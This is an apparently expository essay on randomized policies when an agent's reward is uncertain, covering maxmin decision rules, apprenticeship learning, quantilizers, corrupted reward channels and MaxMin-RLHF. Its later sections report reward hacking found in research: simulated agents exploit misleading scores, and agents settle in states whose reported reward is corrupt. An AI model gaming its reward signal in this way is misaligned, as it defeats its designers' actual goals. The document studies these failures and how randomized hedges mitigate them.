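*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) starts from the reward set and derives the matching bonus or penalty. It assumes that the set is fixed and independent across states. If the set is a ball of radius $\alpha$ around a best estimate, taking the worst case is the same as subtracting $\alpha\,\|\pi_s\|$ in each state, where $\|\pi_s\|$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is greatest for a deterministic choice and smallest for an even mixture. With $r_1$ as the estimate, the agent touches the gem every time until the radius exceeds 1. At a radius of 2, it touches the gem with probability 0.69. By contrast, an entropy bonus of any size makes the agent mix at least a little.

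The equivalence also saves computing time. On a 5-by-5 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by searching for the worst case directly. Both methods gave the same values. For the entropy bonus, the uncertainty set they derive is a box whose edges depend on the policy, which is why randomizing can still be optimal.

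Eysenbach and Levine concluded that a policy trained with an entropy bonus is not robust to the reward it was trained on. This is because every candidate reward has the form $r - \tau \log q$, which is at least as high as $r$ for every action and higher for some, so $r$ itself is not in the set. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the reference gives every action the same probability, this subtracts $\tau \log n$ from every candidate, where $n$ is the number of actions. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the agent's policy, but the candidate with a uniform $q$ is now exactly $r$, so the guarantee covers the training reward.

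### Whether those rewards are anyone's real doubts

Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent can translate uncertainty about its reward into a penalty of this kind, and that this matters most when the agent learns its reward from human behaviour or preferences. How well this works depends on the kind of uncertainty. A ball around the estimated reward is a fair description of many small, unrelated errors, and the matching penalty is an easy way to guard against them. The doubt about the gem and the line is different because it is between two definite readings that are far apart.

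The entropy set contains the rival reading, shifted by a constant. With $r_1$ as the training reward and $\tau = 1$, the distribution $q = (0.88, 0.12)$ gives a candidate that assigns 1.13 to the gem and 2.13 to the line, which is $r_2$ plus 1.13. Every possible gap between the two objects, in either direction, occurs once in the set. The agent still leans towards the gem because of the constant attached to each gap, which comes from a logarithm and not from evidence about the designers. The equivalence also holds only for maxmin. Under minimax regret these constants would cancel, and since the gaps have no upper limit, every policy's largest regret would be infinite.

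Another difference appears when the maze also contains eight grey rocks, worth 0 under both $r_1$ and $r_2$. A maxmin agent with both candidates still chooses between the gem and the line by coin toss and never touches a rock. An agent that learned only $r_1$, with a bonus of $\tau = 1$, touches the gem 23% of the time, the line 9% and a rock 68%. A smaller bonus makes it touch the gem more often but not the line, because at any bonus it is as likely to touch the line as any one rock. A reference policy that makes rocks unlikely would fix this, but whoever writes it must already know that the line matters and the rocks don't.

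An entropy bonus is more useful to an agent that already has both candidates, because it can stop the agent from always choosing the same one of two tied actions. But the scale of the rewards still matters. When $r_2$ gives twice as much reward as $r_1$, the least favourable prior assigns $r_1$ a probability of 2/3, and the gem and the line have equal expected reward. A small bonus then makes the agent choose each half the time, which guarantees a reward of 1/2, while the best mixture guarantees 2/3. To reach that mixture, the agent has to adjust the prior together with the policy. At $\tau = 0.1$, it must raise the probability of $r_1$ from 0.667 to about 0.690 so that it touches the gem two-thirds of the time.

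## Randomizing once, randomizing at every step, and acting many times

So far, the maze agent has mostly had one chance to touch one object. Its guarantee of 0.5 is an average over the outcomes of a single toss, so it actually earns either 1 or 0. If it acts many times, good and bad rounds can offset each other.

Suppose the maze resets after every touch and the agent goes through it 100 times. The note the designers wrote before the first round applies to every round. The agent sees neither the note nor its own earnings. Each round has the same payoffs as the three-action example.

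### One draw or a hundred

The agent could toss a fair coin once, before the first round, and then go to the same object all 100 times, or it could toss a new coin in every round. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) describes the first kind of plan as a mixture policy, in which the agent draws one policy from a weighted list at the start and runs it to the end. As in the earlier example with two junctions, a single policy that randomizes at every step can reproduce the mixture's state-action frequencies, so the two plans have the same expected return under every reward. Here that return is 50, whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines.

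Since the maxmin rule looks only at expected returns, it is indifferent between the plans, but their results can differ greatly. With a single toss, the agent's average per round is 0 or 1, with equal chances. With 100 tosses, the average is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

It falls between 0.4 and 0.6 about 96% of the time. Discounting weakens this averaging because the early rounds count most. With infinitely many rounds and $\gamma = 0.9$, both plans have an expected return of 5. The agent that tosses once gets 0 or 10. The agent that tosses every round gets a return with a standard deviation of about 1.15, the same relative spread as 19 equally weighted rounds.

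*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticizes how researchers usually handle objectives that are not linear in the frequencies. They apply the objective to expected frequencies, which amounts to averaging over infinitely many runs first. In practice an agent gets one run or a few, and the paper finds a significant mismatch between the infinite-run and finite-run objectives. The worst case over a reward set is also not linear in the frequencies, so an agent that guarantees 50 on average may earn nothing in its only run.

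### Replacing the coin with a schedule

The agent can spread its touches evenly without randomizing. If it goes to the gem in odd rounds and the line in even rounds, it earns exactly 50 under either reward. It only has to know which round it is in. A deterministic policy that looks only at the maze can't alternate, since every round starts in the same place.

With 101 rounds, one is left over. The best fixed plan takes the zigzag in that round and guarantees a total of 50.4, against 50.5 for the coin. The coin's total advantage over the best fixed plan is therefore 0.1 for any odd number of rounds and zero for any even number. The original maze has only one round, so the advantage there is 0.1.

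Discounting makes the rounds unequal, so simple alternation is slightly lopsided. With endless rounds and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts with the gem earns

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 5.26 \;\text{ under } r_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 4.74 \;\text{ under } r_2$$

It guarantees 4.74, compared with 5 for the coin. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two guarantees are 49.75 and 50. The agent can match the coin's guarantee exactly by going, in each round, to whichever object has had less discounted weight so far. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this schedule starts gem, line, line, gem, line, gem, gem, line, and in the long run it earns 5 under either reward. It works whenever $\gamma$ is at least one half. Below that, the first round outweighs all the later ones together, so no schedule can match the coin.

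The agent needs more rounds when it has more candidate rewards to cover. In the earlier case of fifty rewards, each giving 1 for its own action and 0 for the others, choosing uniformly at random guarantees 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A deterministic schedule can try at most 40 of the 50 actions in its first 40 rounds. The later rounds have a total weight of only 0.148, which at least ten untried actions must share. No such schedule can therefore guarantee more than 0.015, so an agent with many candidates and a short horizon still needs to randomize.

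An agent in varied surroundings may not need to count rounds either. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that deterministic policies are enough in atomless problems with several objectives. Atomless means that no single state has a positive probability, as when a position can be any point on a line. The maze agent that used its random starting square in place of a coin flip relied on the same idea, which works only if the square is independent of the goal.

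### What repetition does to the disputes

Raiffa's critics say that the agent should find the worst case for each outcome of the coin flip and then average these. Over many rounds with a single goal, this is like facing a reviewer who watches a recording of the whole run and then picks whichever reading, colour or shape, makes the agent look worse. If the agent touched the gem $X$ times, this reviewer gives it a score of $X$ or $100 - X$, whichever is lower.

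| Plan for 100 rounds | Expected total if the goal is in the note | Expected total if the reviewer picks the goal after the run |
|---|---|---|
| One toss, same object every round | 50 | 0 |
| A new toss every round | 50 | 46 |
| Alternate gem and line | 50 | 50 |
| Zigzag every round | 40 | 40 |

The two calculations differ by 50 for the single toss and by 4 for the hundred tosses. As the number of rounds $n$ grows, the difference per round shrinks roughly as $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. From 16 rounds on, tossing every round beats the zigzag even on the critics' calculation, so a designer no longer needs to know Saito's $\delta$ to choose between tossing and the zigzag. The two calculations agree on alternating because it involves no coin.

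This depends on the goal staying the same throughout. A reviewer who can judge each round by a different goal, after seeing what the agent touched, can give both the alternating agent and the tossing agent nothing. Alternation also follows a pattern, which is a weakness that tossing lacks. If two teams of designers take turns, and the team in charge of odd rounds wants lines while the other wants yellow things, an agent that alternates and goes to the gem in odd rounds earns 0, while an agent that tosses every round still expects 50. An agent can get both kinds of protection by visiting both objects in each pair of rounds and tossing a coin to decide which comes first. This earns exactly 50 if the goal is constant, and an expected 50 if the goal varies independently of the tosses.

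Repetition also makes it easier for the agent to keep to its plan. Suppose there are two rounds and the agent touched the gem in the first. If it now touches the line, its total is 1 under either reward. If it touches the zigzag, its total is 1.4 under $r_1$ but 0.4 under $r_2$. A maxmin agent that counts both rounds therefore prefers the line, as it planned. Counting a round that did happen is much easier to accept than Machina's advice for a single toss, which was to give weight to a branch that never happened.

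An agent that considers only future rounds still goes wrong. In the last round it would take the zigzag, and if it foresees this, it takes the zigzag in both rounds and guarantees 0.8 instead of 1. With endless rounds, every round looks like the first. If the agent re-solves the problem each time and its best schedule always starts with the gem, it will touch the gem forever and may earn nothing. An agent that replans therefore has to keep track of what it has already done.

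### When a schedule cannot replace the coin

Alternation works when payoffs add up across rounds, the agent can reverse its choices, and there are enough rounds. The maze can be changed so that one of these conditions fails.

Suppose each object is in its own room and the door locks permanently behind the agent, so it touches the same object in every later round. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it earns 10 or 0 in the gem room or the line room, and 4 in the zigzag room. Tossing a coin at the entrance to choose between the gem and line rooms guarantees an expected total of 5. The agent chooses only once, so no schedule can match this guarantee, and tossing once is the same plan as tossing at every step. The dispute about timing applies again in full, and the agent again has to stick with the coin's result when the zigzag room looks safer. The coin's guarantee now exceeds the zigzag's by 1, ten times the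 difference in a single round.

An agent can still use a schedule that includes an irreversible action if it can take that action last. If only the gem room locks, the agent can touch the line for seven rounds and then enter the gem room for good. It earns about 5.22 under $r_2$ and 4.78 under $r_1$, so it guarantees slightly more than it would by alternating between unlocked rooms. If it went to the gem first, it would earn nothing under $r_2$.

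Payoffs don't add up when an unfinished job is worthless. Suppose the agent lays one stone per round for 100 rounds, either on a yellow tower or on a diagonal wall. The designers want one of the two, and they value it at 1 if it is finished by the end and at 0 if it isn't. The best plan depends on how many stones each structure needs:

| Stones needed for each | Alternating | A new toss every round | One toss at the start |
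|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.5 |

Each number is the chance that the agent finishes the structure the designers want. If the agent has enough stones for both structures, it should build both. If it doesn't, its chance of finishing the tower and its chance of finishing the wall add up to at most 1, so no plan guarantees more than 0.5. One coin toss at the start guarantees 0.5, while alternating leaves two half-built structures.

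Step-by-step randomization can reproduce the frequencies of any mixture, but only if the state records whatever the reward depends on, which here includes the number of stones on each structure. With those numbers in the state, the step-by-step policy that matches the single draw tosses a coin for the first stone and then always adds to the structure it has started. A policy that tosses for each of the hundred stones has different frequencies, and under the designers' payoffs it is much worse.

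### When the agent can see what it earns

Back in the maze that resets after every touch, suppose the agent can see its payoffs. In the problem with one state and two actions that Grand-Clément uses, the first payoff tells the agent which reward is true. Its first action is right half the time and every later one is right, so its expected return is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives the 9.5 mentioned earlier, against 5 for an agent that cannot see its payoffs.

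Most of the improvement comes from seeing the payoff. An agent that always tries the gem first, without flipping a coin, earns 10 if $r_1$ is true and 9 if $r_2$ is true, so it guarantees 9. Flipping a coin raises the guarantee by 0.5. When the agent can learn which reward is true, randomizing helps only in the rounds before it finds out, which here is one round. In a maze with locking doors, the agent would see the payoff too late to use it.

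The gain from learning vanishes if the reward set is convex. Let the candidates be the averages $q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2$ for every $q$ from 0 to 1, so that the gem pays $q$ in each round and the line pays $1-q$. The agent tries an object at random, works out $q$ from the payoff and then keeps going to the better object. At $\gamma = 0.9$ its expected return is

$$0.5 + 9\,\max\{q,\, 1-q\}$$

This is lowest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 5. The agent learns the reward perfectly in that case, but both objects give a reward of 0.5, so the knowledge is useless.

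Grand-Clément proves that this happens for every convex and compact reward set. By his Proposition 4.2, the set contains a reward function under which even an agent that knows the function from the start earns no more than the best stationary policy guarantees. An agent that sees its payoffs can't do better than this informed agent, so seeing payoffs can't raise the guarantee.

Earlier, adding averages to a set of two rewards did not hurt the agent, because the return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. The return of a learning policy isn't, since its payoffs also determine what it does next. The learner earns an expected 9.5 under both $r_1$ and $r_2$ but only 5 under the reward halfway between them. A designer who adds averages for mathematical convenience therefore changes the problem for an agent that can see its payoffs. The averages belong in the set only if the designers might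 care equally about colour and shape, not merely because it is unknown which of the two they care about.

Even with a convex set, the learner does at least as well for every $q$ as an agent that tosses a coin in every round and ignores its payoffs, though its guarantee is no longer better. If $q$ is 0.8, the learner earns 7.7 and the coin-tossing agent earns 5. The maxmin rule gives both agents a score of 5, so it provides no reason to prefer the learner. Minimax regret favours the learner, whose largest regret is 0.5, compared with 5 for the other agent. If a designer uses the maxmin rule here, it is worth breaking ties in favour of policies that respond to their payoffs.

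### Many agents at once

Instead of one agent acting 100 times, many copies may each act once. The economist Charles Manski has studied the same problem for planners who must choose treatments for a population. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, that infects an entire community. Exactly one of two treatments works, and nobody knows which. Giving a person both is fatal, and everyone must be treated immediately.

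A health agency must choose between two treatments without knowing which one saves everyone who gets it and which one saves no one. If it gives everyone the same treatment, either the whole community lives or the whole community dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive. The split is a hedge for the community but not for any individual, who still gets one treatment and lives or dies. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. Choosing one treatment for everyone by coin toss gives the same expected number of survivors as the split, so the maxmin rule treats them as equal, but the toss carries an even chance that nobody survives.

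For 1,000 copies of the maze agent, each in its own maze with the same note, the possibilities are:

| How the copies choose | Total under either reward |
|---|---|
| One toss that all of them follow | 0 or 1,000 |
| A separate toss for each copy | 500, with a standard deviation of about 16 |
| A list that sends half to the gem and half to the line | exactly 500 |

A designer may get a shared toss by accident. If all the copies start their random number generators from the same seed and receive the same inputs, their separate tosses will all land the same way.

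The copies also have to care about the total. A copy that applies the maxmin rule to its own payoff goes to the zigzag, and if all of them do this, the total is 400. If one copy on the list leaves the gem for the zigzag and the others stay, the total falls from 500 to 499.4 under $r_1$. A copy that applies the rule to the total therefore stays at the gem. It does so because other copies are actually touching the line, whereas an agent that tossed a coin alone would have touched the line only if the coin had landed tails.

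In the x-pox example the two treatments are linked, because if one fails the other works. Often a planner has only separate bounds on how well each treatment does. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) considers a treatment A with a mean outcome between $L_A$ and $U_A$ and a treatment B with a mean outcome between $L_B$ and $U_B$, where either might be better. The reward set is again box-shaped, and the maxmin rule (Manski calls it maximin) gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound, even if the planner is free to split the population.

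Minimax regret splits the population. Suppose a fraction $z$ gets treatment B. If B is better, the planner loses at most $(1-z)(U_B - L_A)$ by giving A to the rest. If A is better, the planner loses at most $z(U_A - L_B)$. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$z = \frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A) + (U_A - L_B)}$$

In Manski's illustration, a school district knows that students complete 2.7 grades of high school on average under its current curriculum. It is considering adding a summer programme, with which the average could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula assigns 1.3/4, or 32.5%, of students to the programme. The largest possible regret is then about 0.88 grades, compared with 1.3 if the district keeps everyone on the current curriculum and 2.7 if it moves everyone to the programme. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) reports more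 generally that, with two actions and doubt about which is better, the minimax-regret rule always randomizes, and a planner who cannot randomize has a larger maximum regret.

A split population also provides evidence. In a version of x-pox with two waves of infection, the agency splits the early cases, sees which treatment works and saves everyone who falls ill later. Half the early cases survive and so do all the later ones, which has the same structure as Grand-Clément's formula for a single agent that sees its payoffs. The school district learns more slowly, because it takes four years to see how many grades a student completes. Manski has it recalculate the split for each new cohort:

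| Years since the start | Possible average under the programme | Share of new students assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

At each stage the district does the best it can for the current cohort by minimax regret, so it doesn't ask any students to take a risk for the benefit of later ones. A maxmin district would have compared 2.7 with a worst case of 0 and kept every student on the old curriculum, so it would never have found out that the programme was better. The programme works in this example, but if it had led students to complete no grades at all, the first cohort would have lost the full 0.88 on average.

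People may object to a split that gives them the worse treatment. Manski distinguishes two senses in which a policy can treat equals equally, beforehand and afterwards. Random assignment meets the first, because everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but not the second, because people who are alike in every observable way end up with different treatments. Democratic societies usually want the same treatment for everyone afterwards, as with income tax, though they accept random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries. A planner could also hedge by splitting the population alphabetically, but random assignment is fairer because it gives each person the same chance of the treatment that works. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment can rule out splitting, and a planner who must then choose a single treatment for everyone has less protection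 against error.

Splitting also fails if one person's treatment affects another's outcome. Manski's example is carbon emissions policy, where governments could apply different rules to different emitters, but everyone would share the resulting climate. Copies of an agent that work on the same project have a similar problem. If 100 copies each lay one stone, and the tower and the wall need 60 stones each, sending 50 copies to each finishes neither. They would do better to follow a single shared coin toss, which gives them an even chance of finishing the structure the designers want.

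## Randomized hedges in reinforcement learning and AI safety proposals

Since at least 2004, reinforcement learning researchers have built programs that draw one policy at random at the start of a run and follow it to the end. The first such programs learned a task by watching a person do it. Later proposals use random choice to limit the damage from an incomplete goal or a faulty reward signal.

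### Learning from an expert whose reward is unknown

A driver trades off speed, distance to other cars, choice of lane and much else, and few drivers could say exactly how. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, admit that they couldn't write down a reward function for driving well, although they can drive. They have the program watch an expert and assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi$, such as whether the car has just hit something. The weights $w$ are unknown, so the reward set contains one function for each possible choice of weights. A policy's return is

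$$R(\pi, w) = w \cdot \Phi(\pi)$$

where $\Phi(\pi)$ lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy is expected to collect. Two policies with nearly the same totals earn nearly the same return whatever the weights are. The program can therefore match the expert's totals without ever learning what the expert wants.

It does this by building a list of policies. At each step it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Then, for any weights, at least one policy on the list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, though which one depends on the weights.

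Abbeel and Ng give two ways to choose a final policy. The designer can inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, which requires looking at no more than $k+1$ of them if there are $k$ features. Or the program can compute the mixture of policies whose feature totals are closest to the expert's, draw one policy from it at the start of each run, and follow that policy throughout. The random draw then replaces the designer's judgement. In tests on simulated grids, they scored the best policy on the list instead of the mixture, so those tests don't show how well the random draw works.

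A program that matches the expert also copies the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), set up a game instead. The program picks a mixture $\psi$ of deterministic policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst next to the expert, whose feature totals are $\Phi_E$:

$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \big[\, w \cdot \Phi(\psi) - w \cdot \Phi_E \,\big]$$

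The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the designer has to know which features are good and which are bad, but does not need to know how much each one matters.

In the three-action example, let the features be yellowness and likeness to a diagonal line. The gem has feature totals (1, 0), the red line (0, 1) and the zigzag (0.4, 0.4). Suppose the expert always touches the zigzag. A program that matches the expert earns 0.4. Choosing between the gem and the line with a fair coin earns 0.5 on average under any weights, so the program can beat the expert by $v^* = 0.1$ without knowing the true weights.

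Syed and Schapire's method finds this mixture by repeated play. It starts with equal weights on the two features and computes a best policy for them, say going to the gem. Because that policy did well on yellowness, the method lowers yellowness's weight, and going to the line becomes the best policy. Going to the line brings the weights back to equal, and the cycle repeats. After an even number of rounds, half the computed policies go to the gem and half to the line, so the method returns an equal chance of each. It never chooses the zigzag, because for any weights one of the other two objects is worth at least 0.5.

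They prove that after enough rounds the mixture's return is at least the expert's return plus $v^*$, minus a small error. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 10 features to 100 doubles it. By their comparison, the same increase in features raises the number of rounds for Abbeel and Ng's method about twentyfold. If there is no expert, setting $\Phi_E$ to zero turns the game into the maxmin rule over a reward set.

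They also point out that at least one deterministic policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own, since an average can't exceed all the values it averages. In the maze, that is the policy of going to the gem if the designers want yellow things, and the policy of going to the line if they want lines. A designer who recognizes good behaviour on sight can pick out that policy, but a program that doesn't know the weights can't.

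*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) simplifies the computation by using repeated play, in which each round needs only an ordinary planner for a known reward. It proves that an equal mixture of the resulting policies falls short of the best worst case by an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. A theorem cited in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) then allows the mixture to be converted into a single stochastic policy of equal value, as in the earlier example with two junctions.

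The weights can also range over a ball, and the designer may have a best guess $\hat r$ in place of an expert. Suppose the true reward lies within a distance $\alpha$ of $\hat r$, measured over all states and actions together. The worst return of a policy with state-action frequencies $\mu$ is then

$$\mu \cdot \hat r \;-\; \alpha\, \|\mu\|$$

Derman and colleagues, whose penalty appeared earlier, put a separate ball around the reward in each state. For a deterministic policy that divides its time equally among 100 states, with frequencies scaled to add up to 1, separate balls subtract $\alpha$, because the reward can be off by the full amount in every state at once. A single ball subtracts only $\alpha/10$, because it limits the combined error across all states. Under a single ball, a policy can therefore hedge just by visiting many states, and randomizing is one of several ways to do that.

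### Quantilizers

If the designers of an apprenticeship learning system care about something that isn't on its list of features, no choice of weights will protect it. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed a way of choosing randomly that protects against harms nobody has listed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes her work, gives the example of a program that trades shares for profit without regard for whether it causes a market crash.

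Her agent, a quantilizer, starts from a distribution $D$ over actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by the score it has been given and picks at random, in proportion to $D$, from the top fraction $q$. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. No action can then be more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. If $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution and $c$ is any cost function that is never negative,

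$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\text{for every } a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

So a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, only that it is low on average when people act normally.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 plans, each equally likely under $D$, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. One unknown plan does hidden damage of 2, in the same units as the score, so the average damage under $D$ is 0.002.

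| The agent picks at random from | Average score | Expected damage, if the bad plan is among them | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 plans | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| The top 500 | 0.75 | 0.004 | 0.746 |
| The top 100 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| The top 10 | 0.995 | 0.2 | 0.795 |
| The best plan only | almost 1 | 2 | about −1 |

The best guarantee, about 0.937, comes from picking at random among the top 63 plans. This is the maxmin rule again. The reward set contains the score minus hidden damage, for every possible pattern of damage that averages at most 0.002 under $D$, and the agent randomizes to keep the probability of any single plan low. A deterministic agent could lose 2, or 2,000 if there were a million plans with the same average damage.

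Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this guarantee holds. He splits the true reward into the score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least $-k$ under the human demonstrations. If the hidden part can never be positive, some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy, as Taylor proved. If it can be as high as $c$, the guarantee becomes

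$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{score}] \;-\; \frac{k}{q} \;-\; \frac{1-q}{q}\, c$$

The last term is large even for a modest $c$. In the example, suppose any plan can do up to 0.1 of hidden good. Picking from the top 100 plans then guarantees only 0.03, down from 0.93. If the other 900 plans each do 0.1 of hidden good, the top 100 can do 0.92 of hidden harm on average without lowering the human average below −0.002. The agent's best option is to pick from about the top 450, which guarantees 0.65. Carey shows that if neither hidden harm nor hidden good has a limit, only imitating people guarantees anything. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden good doesn't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating people or taking the highest-scoring action, not from anything in between.

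Much of what people do is good for reasons that scores leave out. The post *When to use quantilization* argues that the actions of people or AI systems can bring astronomical benefits or harms, and that a fully general, autonomous task may have complicated effects long after the action. The case for a quantilizer is stronger when the task is narrow and the score leaves out only harms.

Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which he gave the agent a misleading score. A car that should have driven to a finish line scored points for how far right it was. A hopping robot that should have moved forward scored points for leaning. In a pinball game, the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the agent that maximized its score did poorly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation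 of the human players in the car and pinball tasks, although pinball was the only task where the theory's guarantee applied. In the hopping task, the quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than imitation.

That success provides little evidence about randomizing, because the hopping robot did not draw its movements at random. At each joint, it made the average of the movements its network predicted. Its advantage came from learning from better demonstrations.

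Taylor's bound also weakens when an agent makes many decisions, which MIRI lists among the method's limits. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions, each between two options that people choose equally often. A 0.5-quantilizer takes the higher-scoring option every time, so it always produces a sequence that people would produce about once in a million tries. If the hidden costs of the decisions add up, the total is still at most twice the human average. If the harm depends on the whole sequence, as when 20 small edits to a program together open a security hole, the bound rises to about a million times the human average.

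The agent can keep the factor of 2 by quantilizing once over whole sequences. It must then follow the sequence it draws, just as the maze agent must follow its coin toss. If it keeps redrawing until it gets a plan it scores highly, it becomes a maximizer again.

A designer can approximate a quantilizer with a language model by sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's cost bound holds with $n$ in place of $1/q$. Like Taylor's, this bound is relative to the starting distribution. If the model already writes harmful responses one time in a thousand, the best of 100 could be harmful up to a tenth of the time. MIRI notes more generally that the method depends strongly on the choice of $D$.

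### Rewards that some states report wrongly

Quantilizers assume that the score leaves something out. A reward signal can also be plainly false in some places, as when a sensor breaks. Everitt and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that sees a reward in every state, where up to $q$ states may report a reward that differs from the true one. The agent doesn't know which states these are. (Here $q$ is a number of states, not a fraction.)

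Everitt and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence can do almost as badly as possible when some states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward may differ from the true reward. So can an ordinary agent that maximizes the observed reward. Without information about which states are corrupt, the Bayesian agent ends up favouring one particular observed value. If that value belongs to a corrupt state, the agent stays there forever.

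Their alternative is to visit every state, collect those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, pick one of them at random and stay there. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can stay wherever it likes, and for any $\delta$ at least a share $1-\delta$ of the states have a reward of $\delta$ or more. With 10,000 states of which at most 10 are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968. At least 316 states pass it, so the chance of picking an honest one is at least 306 in 316, or 0.968. The agent therefore earns at least $0.968 \times 0.968 \approx 0.94$ per step on average, and its regret is at most 0.06. The general bound is

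$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. It rises quickly with the share of corrupt states, to 0.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 10%.

Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing helps because corruption tends to occur in the states that a reward-maximizing agent seeks out, and that it would not help if the corruption fell on states at random. They compare it to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, a program that is fast on most lists but slow on certain ones. Shuffling makes the program more reliable.

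It also matters whether the agent randomizes over actions, states or policies. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to the same corrupt state, which reports 1 but is worth 0. An agent that occasionally picks random actions, or picks actions with probabilities that rise with their scores, spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, as the agent with an entropy bonus spent most of its time on grey rocks. An agent that picks one of the two states at random is in the honest one half the time. Drawing among high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason as randomizing over actions, if many of those policies collect their reward in the same corrupt state. For problems where the agent can't stay in one state, Everitt and colleagues define a version that draws among policies supported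 by different states. It has to estimate the value of every stationary policy first, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### Training on several people's preferences

Current language models learn partly from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove an impossibility result for training on a single reward model when people's preferences differ. They propose keeping $K$ reward models, one for each kind of preference, and choosing the policy with the highest lowest score:

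$$\max_{\pi} \min_{k} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,r_k\,]$$

They tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with one preference for positive sentiment and another for conciseness, and on the larger Tulu2-7B.

The formula is the maxmin rule, but the reward models describe different people's preferences and are all correct, rather than being competing guesses about one goal. A mixture of responses therefore gives each person a chance of getting the response they like, but doesn't hedge against uncertainty about the true reward. With sentiment and conciseness, a mixture may not be necessary, because one response can be both short and cheerful, like a zigzag worth more than 0.5 to both sides. Max-min training needs random choice more when two groups want opposite things from the same prompt.

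*MPO* (2025), a later paper, relates this to a simpler method that gives each reward model a fixed weight and maximizes the weighted average. It shows that choosing the weights that make the best achievable average as low as possible, which are the least favourable weights from earlier, leads to the max-min objective. It also says that both methods have notable practical limitations, and proposes doing the mixing in a post-processing step instead.

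The way a designer mixes trained models affects the outcome. Suppose one model, trained for $r_1$, touches the gem 80% of the time, the zigzag 18% and the line 2%, and a second, trained for $r_2$, swaps the percentages for the gem and the line. Tossing a coin to decide which model acts gives 41% to each of the gem and the line, and guarantees 0.48. Multiplying the two models' probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling gives 42% to the zigzag and 29% to each of the others, because one model gives the gem only 2% and the other gives the line only 2%. That guarantees 0.46. If the zigzag were worth 0.6, the coin would guarantee 0.52 and the product 0.54. Multiplying favours compromises such as the zigzag, so it raises the guarantee only when the compromise is worth enough.

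Max-min training also has the scaling problem. In the usual model of preference comparisons, only the difference between two responses' scores affects which one people prefer. Adding a constant to one group's reward model therefore doesn't change how well it fits the data, but it can change which group the training treats as worst off. A designer who wants to protect a minority has to set each model's zero point some other way, for example by having every group's model give the same standard response a score of 0.

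### Asking, compromising or playing safe

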